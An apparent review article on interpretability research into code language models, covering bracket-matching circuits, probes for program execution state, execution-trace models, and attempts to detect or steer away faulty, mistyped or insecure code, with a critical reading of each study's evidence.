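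The result is good evidence that these models already contained the information needed for the right answer. It is less direct evidence that the unreliable components caused the errors, because the researchers amplified some heads instead of removing others. The prompts also differed only in a three-digit number and in how many times `str(` appeared, so a head could do well on them without being able to match brackets in ordinary code. Rai and colleagues say that synthetic data may have exaggerated their method's effect.

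Amplifying 20 heads caused little harm on HumanEval, a separate benchmark of 164 Python problems. CodeLlama-7b's score fell from 30.5% to 29.9%, a difference of one problem. Pythia-6.9b solved one more problem, and Llama2-7b's score rose from 11.6% to 17.1%.

Amplifying the heads in circuits found by activation patching worked about as well in the larger models, but not in most of the smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium with its top ten heads already amplified, also amplifying five heads that patching had identified at earlier token positions cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%. Intervening on a component can therefore hurt performance even when the task depends on it. These five heads pass information to other components and do not affect the output directly, so amplifying them may disrupt the components that read from them.

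There may also be more than one adequate set of heads. In Pythia-6.9b, each of the two methods found four heads that the other missed, and amplifying either group corrected nearly all the errors. A single circuit diagram for this model would probably leave out other mechanisms that work.

### A 26-component circuit in Pythia-1B

The prompts so far required a model to count brackets of one type. With several types, it also has to track which one to close. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* traces how Pythia-1B, an ordinary dense model, does this on artificial strings with up to four types of bracket. Pythia-1B was trained on general text that includes source code, but not specifically on this task.

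Pythia-1B predicted the right closing bracket 61.4% of the time when one came next in the string. This understates its ability, because another opening bracket is also valid in most of these positions, and 77% of its errors were opening brackets. Among only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one highest 86% of the time.

Pythia-1B has 144 components, counting attention heads and MLP layers. To find the circuit, the researchers removed each one in turn, and separately rebuilt the computation by restoring components one at a time. They used further interventions and probes to assign roles to 26 components in five stages:

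| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| encode the current token | first MLP and all eight heads in its layer |
| update the record of open brackets | five MLPs and three heads |
| read the type of the innermost open bracket | five heads in later layers |
| convert the type to a closing bracket | one MLP |
| shape the final prediction | last three MLPs |

The record of open brackets resembles a stack, except that the model stores it as a sum of vectors. Each place in the stack has one vector for being occupied and another for the type of bracket in it. After `( [`, the relevant part of the residual stream is approximately

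```
constant + occupied(1) + round(1) + occupied(2) + square(2)
```

For six places and four types, these vectors span a *stack subspace* of 24 dimensions. The researchers removed this subspace from the outputs of the eight components in the second stage and tested the model on new strings. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

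Removing the stack subspace reduced the logit difference between the right closing bracket and a wrong one to 37% of its original value, while removing random subspaces left it between 97% and 102%. The model therefore uses these directions to decide which bracket to close, and the lower accuracy wasn't only due to the model opening new brackets more often. Sharma and colleagues had found that removing depth directions barely affected their small models, but the stack subspace also contains the type of each bracket, which determines the right closing bracket.

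The account is incomplete. The model retained 76% of the logit difference when the researchers kept only the parts of the components' outputs that they could name, such as token, position, stack and answer. One of the heads that read the bracket type attended most to the matching bracket in only about 18% of cases, so the researchers could not have identified its role from its attention map alone.

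Parts of the circuit also work against the correct answer, as in the models that Rai and colleagues studied. The last three MLPs tend to lower the score of the correct bracket, and removing the answer directions from any one of them raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

The researchers also followed the circuit through 154 versions of the model saved during training. Before training began, a probe could read bracket depth fairly well from the second layer, with an R² of 0.86 (where 1 is a perfect prediction) on strings with two bracket types. By contrast, the R² for the distance to the innermost open bracket rose from 0.03 to 0.68 during training. A successful depth probe is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about brackets.

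The components' roles also changed during training. One head in layer 7 helped with the task early, but by step 32,000, removing it improved the result. At that step, tests that remove one component at a time would have missed the combined effect of the eight heads in the first layer. The effects of removing each head alone summed to almost zero, but removing all eight together lowered the logit difference by 2.8, out of about 3.6.

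## Do models represent what a program does when it runs?

A model can close every bracket in `area` without computing that `area(3, 4)` returns 15, or that `h + 1` equals 5 during that call. That 5 appears nowhere in the code, so if a probe can read it from the model's activations, either the model or the probe computed it, and it is hard to tell which.

### A robot on a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) studies this question using Karel, a teaching language. Karel programs move a robot around an eight-by-eight grid, where some squares contain obstacles or markers. The experiment used five commands. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle blocks it, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` turn it on the spot, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square.

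The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each on five random grids.
2. They wrote each example out as text, with the five starting grids and five final grids first and the program after them. The grids in between never appeared.
3. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch to predict the next token of this text.
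4. They gave the model 10,000 new sets of starting and final grids and had it write a program for each.
5. They trained probes to predict the robot's unseen intermediate states from the model's activations.

By the end of training, 92.4% of the model's programs turned all five starting grids into the right final ones. The researchers used constrained decoding, so every output was a valid program and the figure measures only whether it did the right thing. Progress was uneven, and Jin and Rinard divide it into three phases:

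| Phase | Part of training | Correct programs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbling | first half | about 10% | highly repetitive |
| syntax acquisition | third quarter | 10% to 25% | increasingly varied |
| semantics acquisition | last quarter | 25% to over 90% | about as varied as before |

At one point in the babbling phase, the model wrote the same program, `pickMarker` nine times, for every set of grids.

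The probes had to predict the robot's state after a command ran: the direction it faced, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Their input was the model's activations at the step where it generated that command, averaged over all layers. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. A linear probe scored 63.2%, one with a single hidden layer 79.1%, and one with two hidden layers 82.3%.

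The scores rose with the share of correct programs over the second half of training (R² between 0.82 and 0.90). This correlation alone is weak evidence of a connection, because many things about a model improve as it trains.

The researchers also checked whether the model could be recalling grids from its training data. Every training program had at least six commands, so the model had never seen the result of running a shorter one. The largest probe still got the robot's position right 93.3% of the time after one command and 74.9% after five, so recall cannot explain the whole result.

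### Changing what the commands mean

The activations may contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe may learn to execute the list. Jin and Rinard call this the *syntactic record* hypothesis. To test it, they kept the program text and the activations the same but changed what the commands mean. A control task with random labels cannot test the hypothesis, because random states do not follow from the commands by any rule that a probe could learn.

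In the "flip" version, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` and `putMarker` turn it left, and `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right. Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0) facing north, with no obstacles nearby, and the program is `turnRight` followed by `move`:

| | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0), north | (0, 0), north | (0, 0), north |
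| after `turnRight` | (0, 0), east | (0, 0), west | (0, 1), north |
| after `move` | (1, 0), east | (−1, 0), west | (0, 1), west |

The researchers computed the new states for every program and trained new probes to predict them from the old activations. If the activations hold only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. But if they hold the robot's actual state, a new probe has to convert that state into a different one, which should lower its score. The scores in per cent were:

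| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The largest probe lost 1.7 points under the flip and 6.2 under the adversarial meanings. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents the semantics of its programs and that the probes did not simply learn those semantics themselves.

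The larger drop is difficult to interpret because the adversarial task is probably harder. Under the original meanings, two of the five commands affect only markers, which the probe doesn't have to predict. Under the adversarial meanings, every command turns or moves the robot. A probe could therefore do worse on the adversarial states even if the model stored only a list of commands.

The flip is a fairer comparison because it produces mirror images of the original paths wherever obstacles do not interfere. It is also demanding, because a probe can often work out the mirrored state from the real one. But the final grids in the prompt follow the original meanings, which may give the original probe a more direct clue. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the final grids with empty ones and gave the model the original random programs. The difference almost vanished, with the largest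 probe scoring 63.8% on the original meanings and 63.7% on the flipped ones.

Jin and Rinard still see evidence of interpretation in that experiment. The adversarial score was much lower, at 51.3%, and the linear probe's small advantage on the original meanings grew as the model improved. They also point out that the training data contained no empty final grids, so the model's activations might not have been coherent. It is plausible that this model tracks the robot, but the control does not show how much of the 82.3% comes from the model and how much from the probe.

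The evidence that the model represents states further ahead is thinner. Jin and Rinard compared their probes with a baseline that takes the robot's true current state and assumes it will not change:

| | One command ahead | Two commands ahead |
|---|---|---|
| largest probe | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| no-change baseline | 83.9% | 75.6% |

The baseline wins at one command ahead and narrowly loses at two. It has the advantage of being given the current state, which the probe must read from activations. A probe that read only the current state, with a score of 82.3%, and then assumed no change would presumably score below 79.2%. The activations therefore probably contain some information about the next command, but the final grids in the prompt would also help predict it.

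Karel programs normally include loops and conditions, but the researchers removed both, so each command runs once. Averaging over the layers also hides where in the model any state might be. Most importantly, the researchers changed the probe's labels but not the model's activations, so they did not test whether the model uses the information. They contrast their work with an earlier study of a model trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers edited the model's internal board and its next moves fitted the edited position. A comparable test here would change the robot's encoded direction and check whether the model writes a different turn.

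### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did intervene on the model. Their programs contain 16 assignments and a final query. Here is a shorter example:

```
d=5
e=d
a=3
b=a
c=b
#c:
```

The model has to answer 3, which it can find by tracing `c` to `b`, `b` to `a`, and `a` to 3. The lines for `d` and `e` are distractors. The chains have up to four steps, unlike the direct assignments in the variable-type circuit.

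The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters from scratch on 450,000 such programs. They had to design the programs carefully, because models in early experiments solved simpler versions with shortcuts, such as picking the value of the longest chain. Learning again had three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | the answer is a number |
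| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | the answer is often the number on line 1 or 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 56% to over 99.9% | how to follow the chain |

In the example, the line 1 shortcut would give 5. It worked surprisingly often in the real data because long chains tend to start early in the program. Training runs from six random starting points all went through the same three phases.

To find out how the final model passes a value along, the researchers changed the number at the start of the chain, say from 3 to 7, and patched activations from the changed program into the original run. They looked for the positions where a patch made the model answer 7. For chains that do not start on line 1, these positions formed a path through the program:

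1. The value starts at the token `3`.
2. Attention heads in layers 6 to 9 pass it along the right-hand sides of the later assignments, first to the `a` in `b=a` and then to the `b` in `c=b`.
3. By layer 10, it has reached the `c` in the query.
4. Three heads in layer 11 copy it to the final colon, where the model predicts the answer.

One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps of a chain, which suggests that different steps share a mechanism. But when the answer was on line 1, the first layer usually moved the value directly to the final colon. The model had kept its early shortcut and added the general method to it.

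The residual stream at the right-hand side of an assignment holds both a number and the name of the variable that receives it. The researchers found ten directions that encoded the number and 26 that encoded the name. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the intended effect in 92.2% of cases, and swapping only the name directions had the intended effect in 87.1%, so the model uses both.

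Linear probes failed to recover most of this information. The researchers trained probes at the end of each line to predict the values of all 26 possible variables. Even at the best layer, the probe predicted only 30.9% of the assigned variables correctly and the complete state in 8.9% of cases.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the model tracks only the assignments it needs for the answer. But the query comes last and information in this model flows only from left to right, so the activations on earlier lines cannot depend on which variable the query names. The table of variables seems more likely to be spread over the program, with each line holding its own variable and value. A probe that reads one position would then find only part of the table.

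The account of the value's path is also incomplete. For chains of four steps, patching single positions traced the value only partway. The model also did well on chains of up to 13 steps, provided the answer was not on one of the first two lines. A value can move from one position to another only once per layer, so a 12-layer model cannot be passing it through 13 steps one at a time. The shortcut generalised less well. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

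*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses patching in a similar way, changing only the start of a sequence of actions and looking for the activations that restore the original final state.

### From having the answer to using it

The grid model and the assignment model each learned a single artificial task. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 15 other pretrained models on short Python programs whose answers are single digits.

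At every layer, they ran two tests on the activation at the last position of the prompt. A linear probe tested whether the answer was *available*. To test whether the model could use it, they copied the activation into a second run, whose prompt contained the question but not the code, and ran the remaining layers. They counted the answer as *ready* if the model favoured the right digit, after correcting for the digits it favours on the bare question.

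In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the answer became ready an average of 10.7 layers after it became available, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. The measure takes the first layer at which the probe is right, which could be a lucky guess. The main findings held when the researchers instead required the probe to be right at two or three consecutive layers.

A model can fail at different stages on programs that look equally hard. When the number of arithmetic steps rose from two to four, the share of programs on which the model reached the right answer and kept it fell from 42.6% to 12.6%, mainly because later layers spoiled a right answer the model had already reached. When the depth of nested function calls rose from one to three, the share fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, mostly because the model never reached the right answer.

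The researchers also compared loops with the same steps written out:

```python
# loop                      # written out
x = 2                       x = 2
for _ in range(3):          x = x + 1
    x = x + 1               x = x + 1
                            x = x + 1
```

The answer became available at about the same layer whether the program used a loop or had the loop written out, but it became ready more often with the loop. For programs that update two linked variables, copying the outputs of two late MLP layers from the loop run into the written-out run closed 82.6% of the gap in the right answer's logit and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying MLP outputs from a random program closed 29.5% and corrected none.

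As with the arithmetic neurons in Llama-3-8B, the copied outputs may already have contained the answer. The experiment therefore shows where the two runs start to differ, but not how the model executes a loop. The study also tracks only the final answer, so it doesn't establish whether the values of `x` (3, then 4, then 5) appear one after another inside the model.

### What a variable is for

A real program's complete state may be enormous, and much of it depends on input the model never sees. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* looks for a simpler property, the *role* a variable plays over time. In `i = i + 1`, `i` is a *stepper*, which moves through predictable values. In `total = total + x`, `total` is a *gatherer*, which accumulates values from elsewhere. The two lines have nearly the same syntax tree. Static analysis labelled roles like these in 126,926 files, without running them.

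Linear probes on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters could distinguish variables that had a given role from similar variables that did not. Their average precision was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for an uninformative probe. Giving the variables neutral names made little difference. The researchers then edited programs so that a variable no longer played its role. The probes ranked the original above the edited version in 81–88% of pairs, while a classifier that used only the text of the code did so in 75%.

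When the probes classified variables one at a time, though, they still gave 68–71% of the edited variables the old label. The probes respond to a change of behaviour, but the surrounding code evidently influences them a great deal. They ranked 79–92% of the pairs correctly when they read activations at the end of the statement, but did little better than chance at the variable's own name, because a model that reads from left to right has not yet reached the rest of the assignment.

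Interventions gave little evidence that the models use these representations to choose how a variable behaves. When role-related SAE directions were removed from Gemma 3 12B while it solved short programming problems, the role disappeared in 131 of 187 cases, but the program passed its tests in only 15 of those. Across the three Gemma models tested, these interventions did not reliably produce more role changes with passing tests than interventions on random directions did.

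### Models trained on execution traces

Most code models see programs during training but rarely see what happens when the programs run. The Code World Model, which *CWM* (2025) presents, also trains on recorded Python executions. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), it has 32 billion parameters, and its traces come from sources that include more than 120 million functions. A trace alternates between a line of code and the local variables after that line has run. In simplified form, the one for `area(3, 4)` would be:

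| Line | Result |
|---|---|
| `def area(w, h)` | w = 3, h = 4 |
| `return w * (h + 1)` | returns 15 |

The model learns to write both columns. Even this trace omits the 5, because it records values only between lines. The model therefore has to compute `h + 1` inside its activations or reach 15 some other way.

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, tested how well the model simulates execution. It predicted the right output for 85.0% of the short programs in CruxEval-O, a benchmark like the CRUXEval tasks mentioned earlier, and for 91.4% of a set based on HumanEval. Rahmani then rewrote the failed CruxEval-O programs to show more intermediate values in the trace, for example by splitting nested expressions into separate assignments. This raised accuracy to 90.4%. Accuracy could not have fallen, because he rewrote only programs the model had got wrong, but the increase suggests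 that some errors come from values the trace leaves out.

Text strings caused most of the other errors on CruxEval-O, making up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions. In a separate test, the model computed individual string functions with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If errors were independent, it should get five in a row right about 79% of the time (0.953⁵ ≈ 0.79), but it did so only 25% of the time. With five operations on numbers, lists and other types, it got all 70 test programs right.

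Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. The string `-.` is a single token by itself, but the tokenizer divides `a-.-.b` into tokens that do not include `-.`, so the model may fail to find the separator it has to split on. This explanation fits the errors, but he did not test it by changing the tokenization.

Models fail on long executions for a different reason. In another test, Rahmani gave a model programs in which each line reshuffles the values of five variables, and asked for their values after as many as 128 lines. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. Most of the errors began when the model miscopied the next line of code, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model was still right 90% of the time after 128 lines.

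This shows that the model can update a state reliably, but it doesn't have to keep the state in its activations for long, because at each step it can read the previous values from the trace it has just written. A model that writes `area` without a trace has no such record, so we can't infer from these results whether it tracks execution internally. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* makes the written trace more flexible by training models to predict the state after a debugger command, such as a request to step into a function.

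### Programs that an agent has not yet written

The problem is harder for coding agents, which edit files and run tests over many steps, because they rarely have the whole program in context. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, collected 22,714 runs by agents built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. After each edit, software checked whether the program parsed and whether it passed its tests. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these results from the models' activations.

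The best probe for predicting whether a program passes all tests had an AUROC of 0.83, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 0.50. For predicting whether a program parses, the best AUROC was 0.78 on SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark with several programming languages, but below 0.60 on SWE-Bench-Verified, where over 92% of the program versions parsed. Probes also predicted the results of programs up to about 25 steps ahead better than chance, which Silva and colleagues interpret as evidence that the agents anticipate their own edits.

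There are less striking explanations than foresight. An agent runs tests as it works, so its activations may reflect results it has already read. They may also reflect how hard the task is, which affects both the current program and any later one. The median run contains only two edits in about 52 steps, so the program 25 steps ahead is often the one the agent already has. As in the grid experiment, evidence of foresight would require more accurate predictions than those of a baseline that uses the current result and assumes it will not change.

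## Can a model's internal activity reveal or correct faulty code?

Silva and colleagues trained probes on coding agents, and the probes predicted better than chance whether a program would pass its tests. If a model's activations contain signs of a fault, developers could use those signs as a warning, and steering might prevent some faults. Researchers have tried both detection and steering on wrong type annotations, security flaws and programs that return wrong results.

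A useful fault detector has to outperform trivial rules, such as distrusting every program. It should also respond to the fault itself. Long programs and programs for difficult problems often contain faults, so a detector may be recognising only length or difficulty.

### Predicting failure before the model writes any code

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for SAE features that predict whether Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, will solve a problem. They used MBPP, a set of 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contained a description, three tests and the comment `# Solution:`, and a program counted as correct if it passed all three tests.

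The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, and existing SAEs converted it into features at each of the model's 26 layers. After discarding features that were often active on general text, they ranked the rest by a t-statistic:

```
t = (mean activation before wrong programs − mean activation before right programs)
    / √( variance_wrong / n_wrong + variance_right / n_right )
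```

The means and variances cover only the cases where the feature is active, and n is the number of programs in each group. A feature gets a high t if its activation differs a lot between the groups and varies little within them. The best predictor of failure, with a t of 5.68, was in layer 19. The search covered hundreds of thousands of features, so some would score well by chance. The results on the 40% of problems held back for testing are therefore more informative.

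On those problems the feature had an F1 score of 0.821, and the researchers describe it as a reliable error alarm. But Gemma-2-2b solved only 29.9% of the problems. The published percentages fit a test set of 388 programs, divided as follows:

| | Wrong programs | Right programs |
|---|---|---|
| flagged | 268 | 113 |
| not flagged | 4 | 3 |

The detector flagged nearly every program, including 97% of those that worked. A rule that flagged all 388 programs would have an F1 of 0.824, slightly better than the feature's. The AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold or on how common failure is, was only about 0.6. This means the feature is more active for a randomly chosen wrong program than for a randomly chosen right one about 60% of the time.

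Tahimic and Cheng also chose a feature to predict success, which had a similar AUROC to the failure feature but an F1 of only 0.504. They conclude that the model represents wrong code as an anomaly and has no corresponding representation of right code. However, the F1 scores differ mainly because most programs failed. The success feature beat the F1 of 0.460 that would come from predicting success for every program, while the failure feature did no better than predicting failure for every program.

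The failure rate may also explain why the alarm seemed to improve when the model sampled more randomly. Its F1 rose to 0.986 at a temperature of 1.4, where the model presumably failed far more often. If 97% of programs failed, flagging every program would give an F1 of 0.985.

This detector also takes its reading before the model has written any code, so it would give the same score to a correct program and an incorrect one sampled from the same prompt. At best, it can predict that a problem is too hard for the model. Running the three tests already in the prompt would identify every failure in this experiment.

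### Fixing 11 programs and breaking 17

For steering, the researchers chose features by how exclusively they were active for one group:

```
separation = share of right programs with the feature active
             − share of wrong programs with the feature active
```

The best feature for right programs scored 0.221. Adding its direction, multiplied by 29, to the residual stream fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs (11) and broke 14.66% of the right ones (17), so the steered model solved six fewer problems. One of the repaired programs was a function that should count the characters in a string. It had returned zero for every character, and after steering it counted them with a loop.

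Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the failure feature predicts an error. This would change little with the detector above, which would exempt only three of the 116 working programs from steering.

They also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write the steering direction to the residual stream. This broke 84% of the working programs, while removing a control feature's direction broke 19%. The researchers infer that correct code depends on the direction, but the model may need it to start writing any code, correct or not. The edited model tended to write comments or nothing at all, and the tokens the direction promotes most are spaces, tabs and comment markers.

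Steering the model towards correct programs raised the share of attention on the tests in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points, while steering with a feature for incorrect programs lowered it by 12.7 points. The researchers therefore recommend prompts with more test examples and less description. This may be good advice, but comparing the two kinds of prompt would test it more directly. The feature for incorrect programs also made the model repeat the digit 8, so attention to the tests may have fallen because steering disrupted the model in general.

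### Judging a line by the shape of its computation

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's internal activity line by line as it writes a program. It examines whether the pattern of influence among features, rather than any particular feature, differs between correct and incorrect lines. The model is Gemma-2-2B-it, the version of Gemma-2-2b trained to follow instructions.

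For each line, the software builds an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others and the output:

1. It replaces each MLP with a *transcoder*. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a few active features.
2. It adds an error node for whatever part of the MLP's output the transcoder fails to predict, so that the total matches the original model.
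3. It holds the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at the values they had in this run. The influence of one feature on a later one is then a simple multiplication.
4. It draws an edge between two nodes, with a weight equal to the earlier node's activation times its effect on the later node per unit of activation. If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit adds 0.3 to the input of a later feature, the edge has a weight of 0.6.
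5. It removes the nodes with little influence on the predicted tokens.

The software then summarises the graph as a list of numbers. These include the number of active features, how many come from each layer, how strongly they are active, and how much influence passes through error nodes. Others measure the graph's shape, such as the share of possible edges that exist, the number of disconnected pieces, and how many of the shortest paths run through a single node. The list also includes the probability of the most likely token and the entropy of the output. A set of decision trees learns to predict from these numbers whether the line is correct.

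The numbers don't show what any feature represents, so the classifier could learn that wrong lines tend to have sparser graphs, but not that a line is wrong because the model confused two variables.

He et al. tested the classifier on MBPP problems in Python and their translations into Java and C++. They compared it with eight training-free scores computed from the model's output probabilities or from changes in its hidden states. The table gives the AUROC.

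| Test language | Trained on the same language | Best result when trained on another | Best untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.799 | 0.554 (Java) | 0.514 |
| Java | 0.681 | 0.622 (Python) | 0.575 |
| C++ | 0.722 | 0.593 (Java) | 0.591 |

When trained and tested on the same language, the classifier is clearly better than the untrained scores. It is still far from practical for detecting errors, because catching 95% of the faulty Python lines would mean flagging 78% of the correct ones. Most classifiers tested on a different language scored closer to chance than to the classifier trained on that language, although the researchers describe the transfer as robust. On C++, the classifier trained on Python scored 0.571, below the best untrained score.

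The comparison also favors the classifier, since it learns from labelled lines and the other scores do not. An ordinary probe trained on the hidden states with the same labels would be a fairer baseline, and would show whether the graph reveals anything that the hidden states do not.

The labels create a problem. GPT-4o assigned them without running the code, and it was told to mark any line that violated the task as wrong, along with every later line. If a ten-line function has its first mistake on line 7, lines 8 to 10 are also labelled wrong, even if there is nothing wrong with them. Within a single program, line number alone would therefore perfectly separate the lines labelled right from those labelled wrong, apart from isolated syntax errors.

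The classifier could pick up line number indirectly. Each token has its own active features, so the number of active features tends to grow with the length of the text. This could also explain why the classifier's AUROC on Python rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 on longer programs. He and colleagues attribute the increase to the richer activations that longer programs produce. They report no control for position, such as comparing only lines with the same line number.

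Their evidence for a causal link is one case study. The model was writing a binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range:

```python
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) // 2
    if nums[mid] == target:
        return mid
    elif nums[mid] < target:
        low = mid + 1
    else:
        high = mid        # should be mid - 1
```

With the list `[5]` and the target 3, `high` stays at 0 and the loop never ends. The graph pointed to a middle-layer feature that the researchers interpret as a "greedy matching" heuristic. When they set it to zero, the model wrote `mid - 1`, which shows that the feature affected the choice in this program. Judging whether the graph is a good guide to repairs would require knowing how often such an intervention works, how often it breaks a correct line, and how often zeroing another active feature works just as well.

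Tests can show that this function fails, but not which line is at fault, so a reliable score for each line would add useful information. However, the method takes considerable computation because building each graph requires extra passes through the model, and the researchers skipped prompts of more than 550 characters. They present the method mainly as a scientific instrument and say it should not replace testing.

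### Restoring the right type

Wrong type annotations are easier to study because researchers can create them on purpose. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* does this with StarCoderBase-1B and StarCoderBase-7B, two models trained on code. Each model receives a program with one annotation missing and has to predict it.

The researchers edit a program that the model annotates with the correct type until the model gets the type wrong. The edits, such as renaming variables, never change what the program does. In one 70-line Python file, renaming the variable `config` to `__tmp0` changed the model's prediction from the correct type, `dict` (Python's lookup table), to `Repository`, a made-up type.

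The steering vector for a layer is the average difference in activations between the original and edited programs. The researchers measure it at the last token of the prompt, a marker that asks the model for the missing piece. At the same position in new programs, they add the vectors for five neighbouring layers. The test programs come from different source files, and the model gets every one of them wrong without steering. Here are the percentages that StarCoderBase-1B got right after steering:

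| Tested on | Edits | Python vector | TypeScript vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | renamed types | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| Python | renamed variables | 24 | 24 | 17 |
| Python | removed annotations | 48 | 38 | 20 |
| Python | all three | 36 | 27 | 16 |
| TypeScript | renamed types | 77 | 75 | 11 |
| TypeScript | renamed variables | 20 | 29 | 26 |
| TypeScript | removed annotations | 36 | 41 | 31 |
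| TypeScript | all three | 34 | 51 | 11 |

Steering was very effective when the edits had renamed types. For renamed variables it was little better than a random vector, and in TypeScript the Python vector was worse than a random one. Random vectors corrected up to 31% of the errors, so some wrong predictions were evidently close enough to the right ones that almost any disturbance could change them. Steering the larger model also worked best on renamed types, correcting 84% of the errors in Python and 69% in TypeScript. On renamed variables it corrected only 20% and 26%, though random vectors corrected fewer errors than in the smaller model, at 11% and 9%.

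The vector's success across languages shows that it does more than promote one language's name for a type. The researchers go further and conclude that the models have a general mechanism for predicting types. They think the edits stop a model from recognising that it should predict a type, and that steering reactivates the mechanism. They also found that fine-tuning StarCoderBase-1B on the Python programs with renamed types was about as effective as steering.

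The edited programs contain odd names such as `Type0` and `__tmp0`, so the vector may only encode the difference between ordinary and odd names. Adding it would then make the model treat the program as if its names were normal. Such a vector would also work across languages, because the researchers made the same kinds of edit in both. One could test this by computing a vector from programs edited only by removing annotations, which introduces no odd names, and applying it to programs with renamed types.

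The model had got every test program wrong, so steering could not reduce accuracy. A developer would not know in advance which predictions are wrong and would have to steer the correct ones too. The study does not measure how many correct predictions steering would spoil, and the MBPP experiment shows that it can spoil more than it repairs.

A type checker can already flag errors like `Repository`, a type the program doesn't define. But it can't supply the missing annotation, and it may accept several types when only one matches what the programmer meant. Steering could help in these cases if it turns out to have little effect on correct predictions.

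### Do models recognise a security flaw as they write it?

A program can pass its tests and still be insecure. Both of these lines of Python look up a room in a database by name:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Both lines return the same rows for the name `kitchen`. But if someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the first line causes the database to read part of it as a command and return every room. The second line treats any input as a name. Ordinary tests rarely include such input, so developers also use static analysers, which look for known patterns of insecure code without running the program.

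Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, asked whether models know more about such flaws than they report. They used pairs of vulnerable and secure code covering nine categories of flaw. They first asked three Qwen2.5-Coder models whether each sample was vulnerable, with a description of the flaw and four labelled examples in the prompt. They then trained a linear probe for each category on the activations at the last token. The accuracies in per cent were:

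| | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| asking the model | 51 | 49 | 40 |
| probe, without examples in the prompt | 66 | 68 | 75 |
| probe, with examples in the prompt | 69 | 79 | 82 |

Guessing would give 50%. The activations therefore contain information that is missing from the models' yes-or-no answers. The comparison overstates the difference somewhat, because each probe was trained on roughly 50 to 150 labelled samples, while the prompt contained four.

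The probes may also have learned to recognise particular words or symbols. A repair often leaves a visible trace, such as the question mark in the safe query above, and a classifier trained only on the text could detect it. Comparing the probes with such a classifier would show how much the model's processing adds. The probes were trained on existing code, so their accuracy is evidence about how the models read code, not about what they represent while writing it.

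Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, make the stronger claim that models are "often aware" of vulnerabilities as they generate insecure code. To find a direction for security, they gave each model prompts with a secure and an insecure snippet, labelled (A) and (B) in random order, and asked it to choose. They then added each answer in turn and compared the activations:

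```
security vector = average over prompts of
                  ( activation after the secure answer − activation after the insecure answer )
```

The vector stabilized with about 50 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the two answers were clearly separate around layer 15 of 32. Vectors from Python, C++ and Java samples were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.58 to 0.95 across five models (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The Python security vector was less similar to a vector for functional correctness, at 0.02 to 0.44, so the models seem to represent the two properties at least partly separately.

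The claim about awareness depends on comparing this vector with the activation at each token of a program. Wendlinger and colleagues show the result for two functions that hash passwords. The three tokens most aligned with the vector are all in the secure function, and the three most opposed to it are in the insecure one, which uses the outdated MD5 method. This single example does not establish how often models recognise their own flaws.

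Timing is also a problem, because the activation at a token exists only after the model has chosen that token. A strong reading at the name `md5` shows that the model associates the name with insecurity after reading it, but not that the association was present when the model chose the name. A reading at the previous token would be better evidence of that.

An algorithm's name can also mislead. MD5 is a poor way to protect passwords but adequate for checking whether a file was damaged by accident. If the vector reacted equally to both uses, it would be tracking the name. A reaction only to the password use would be much better evidence that the model represents the flaw.

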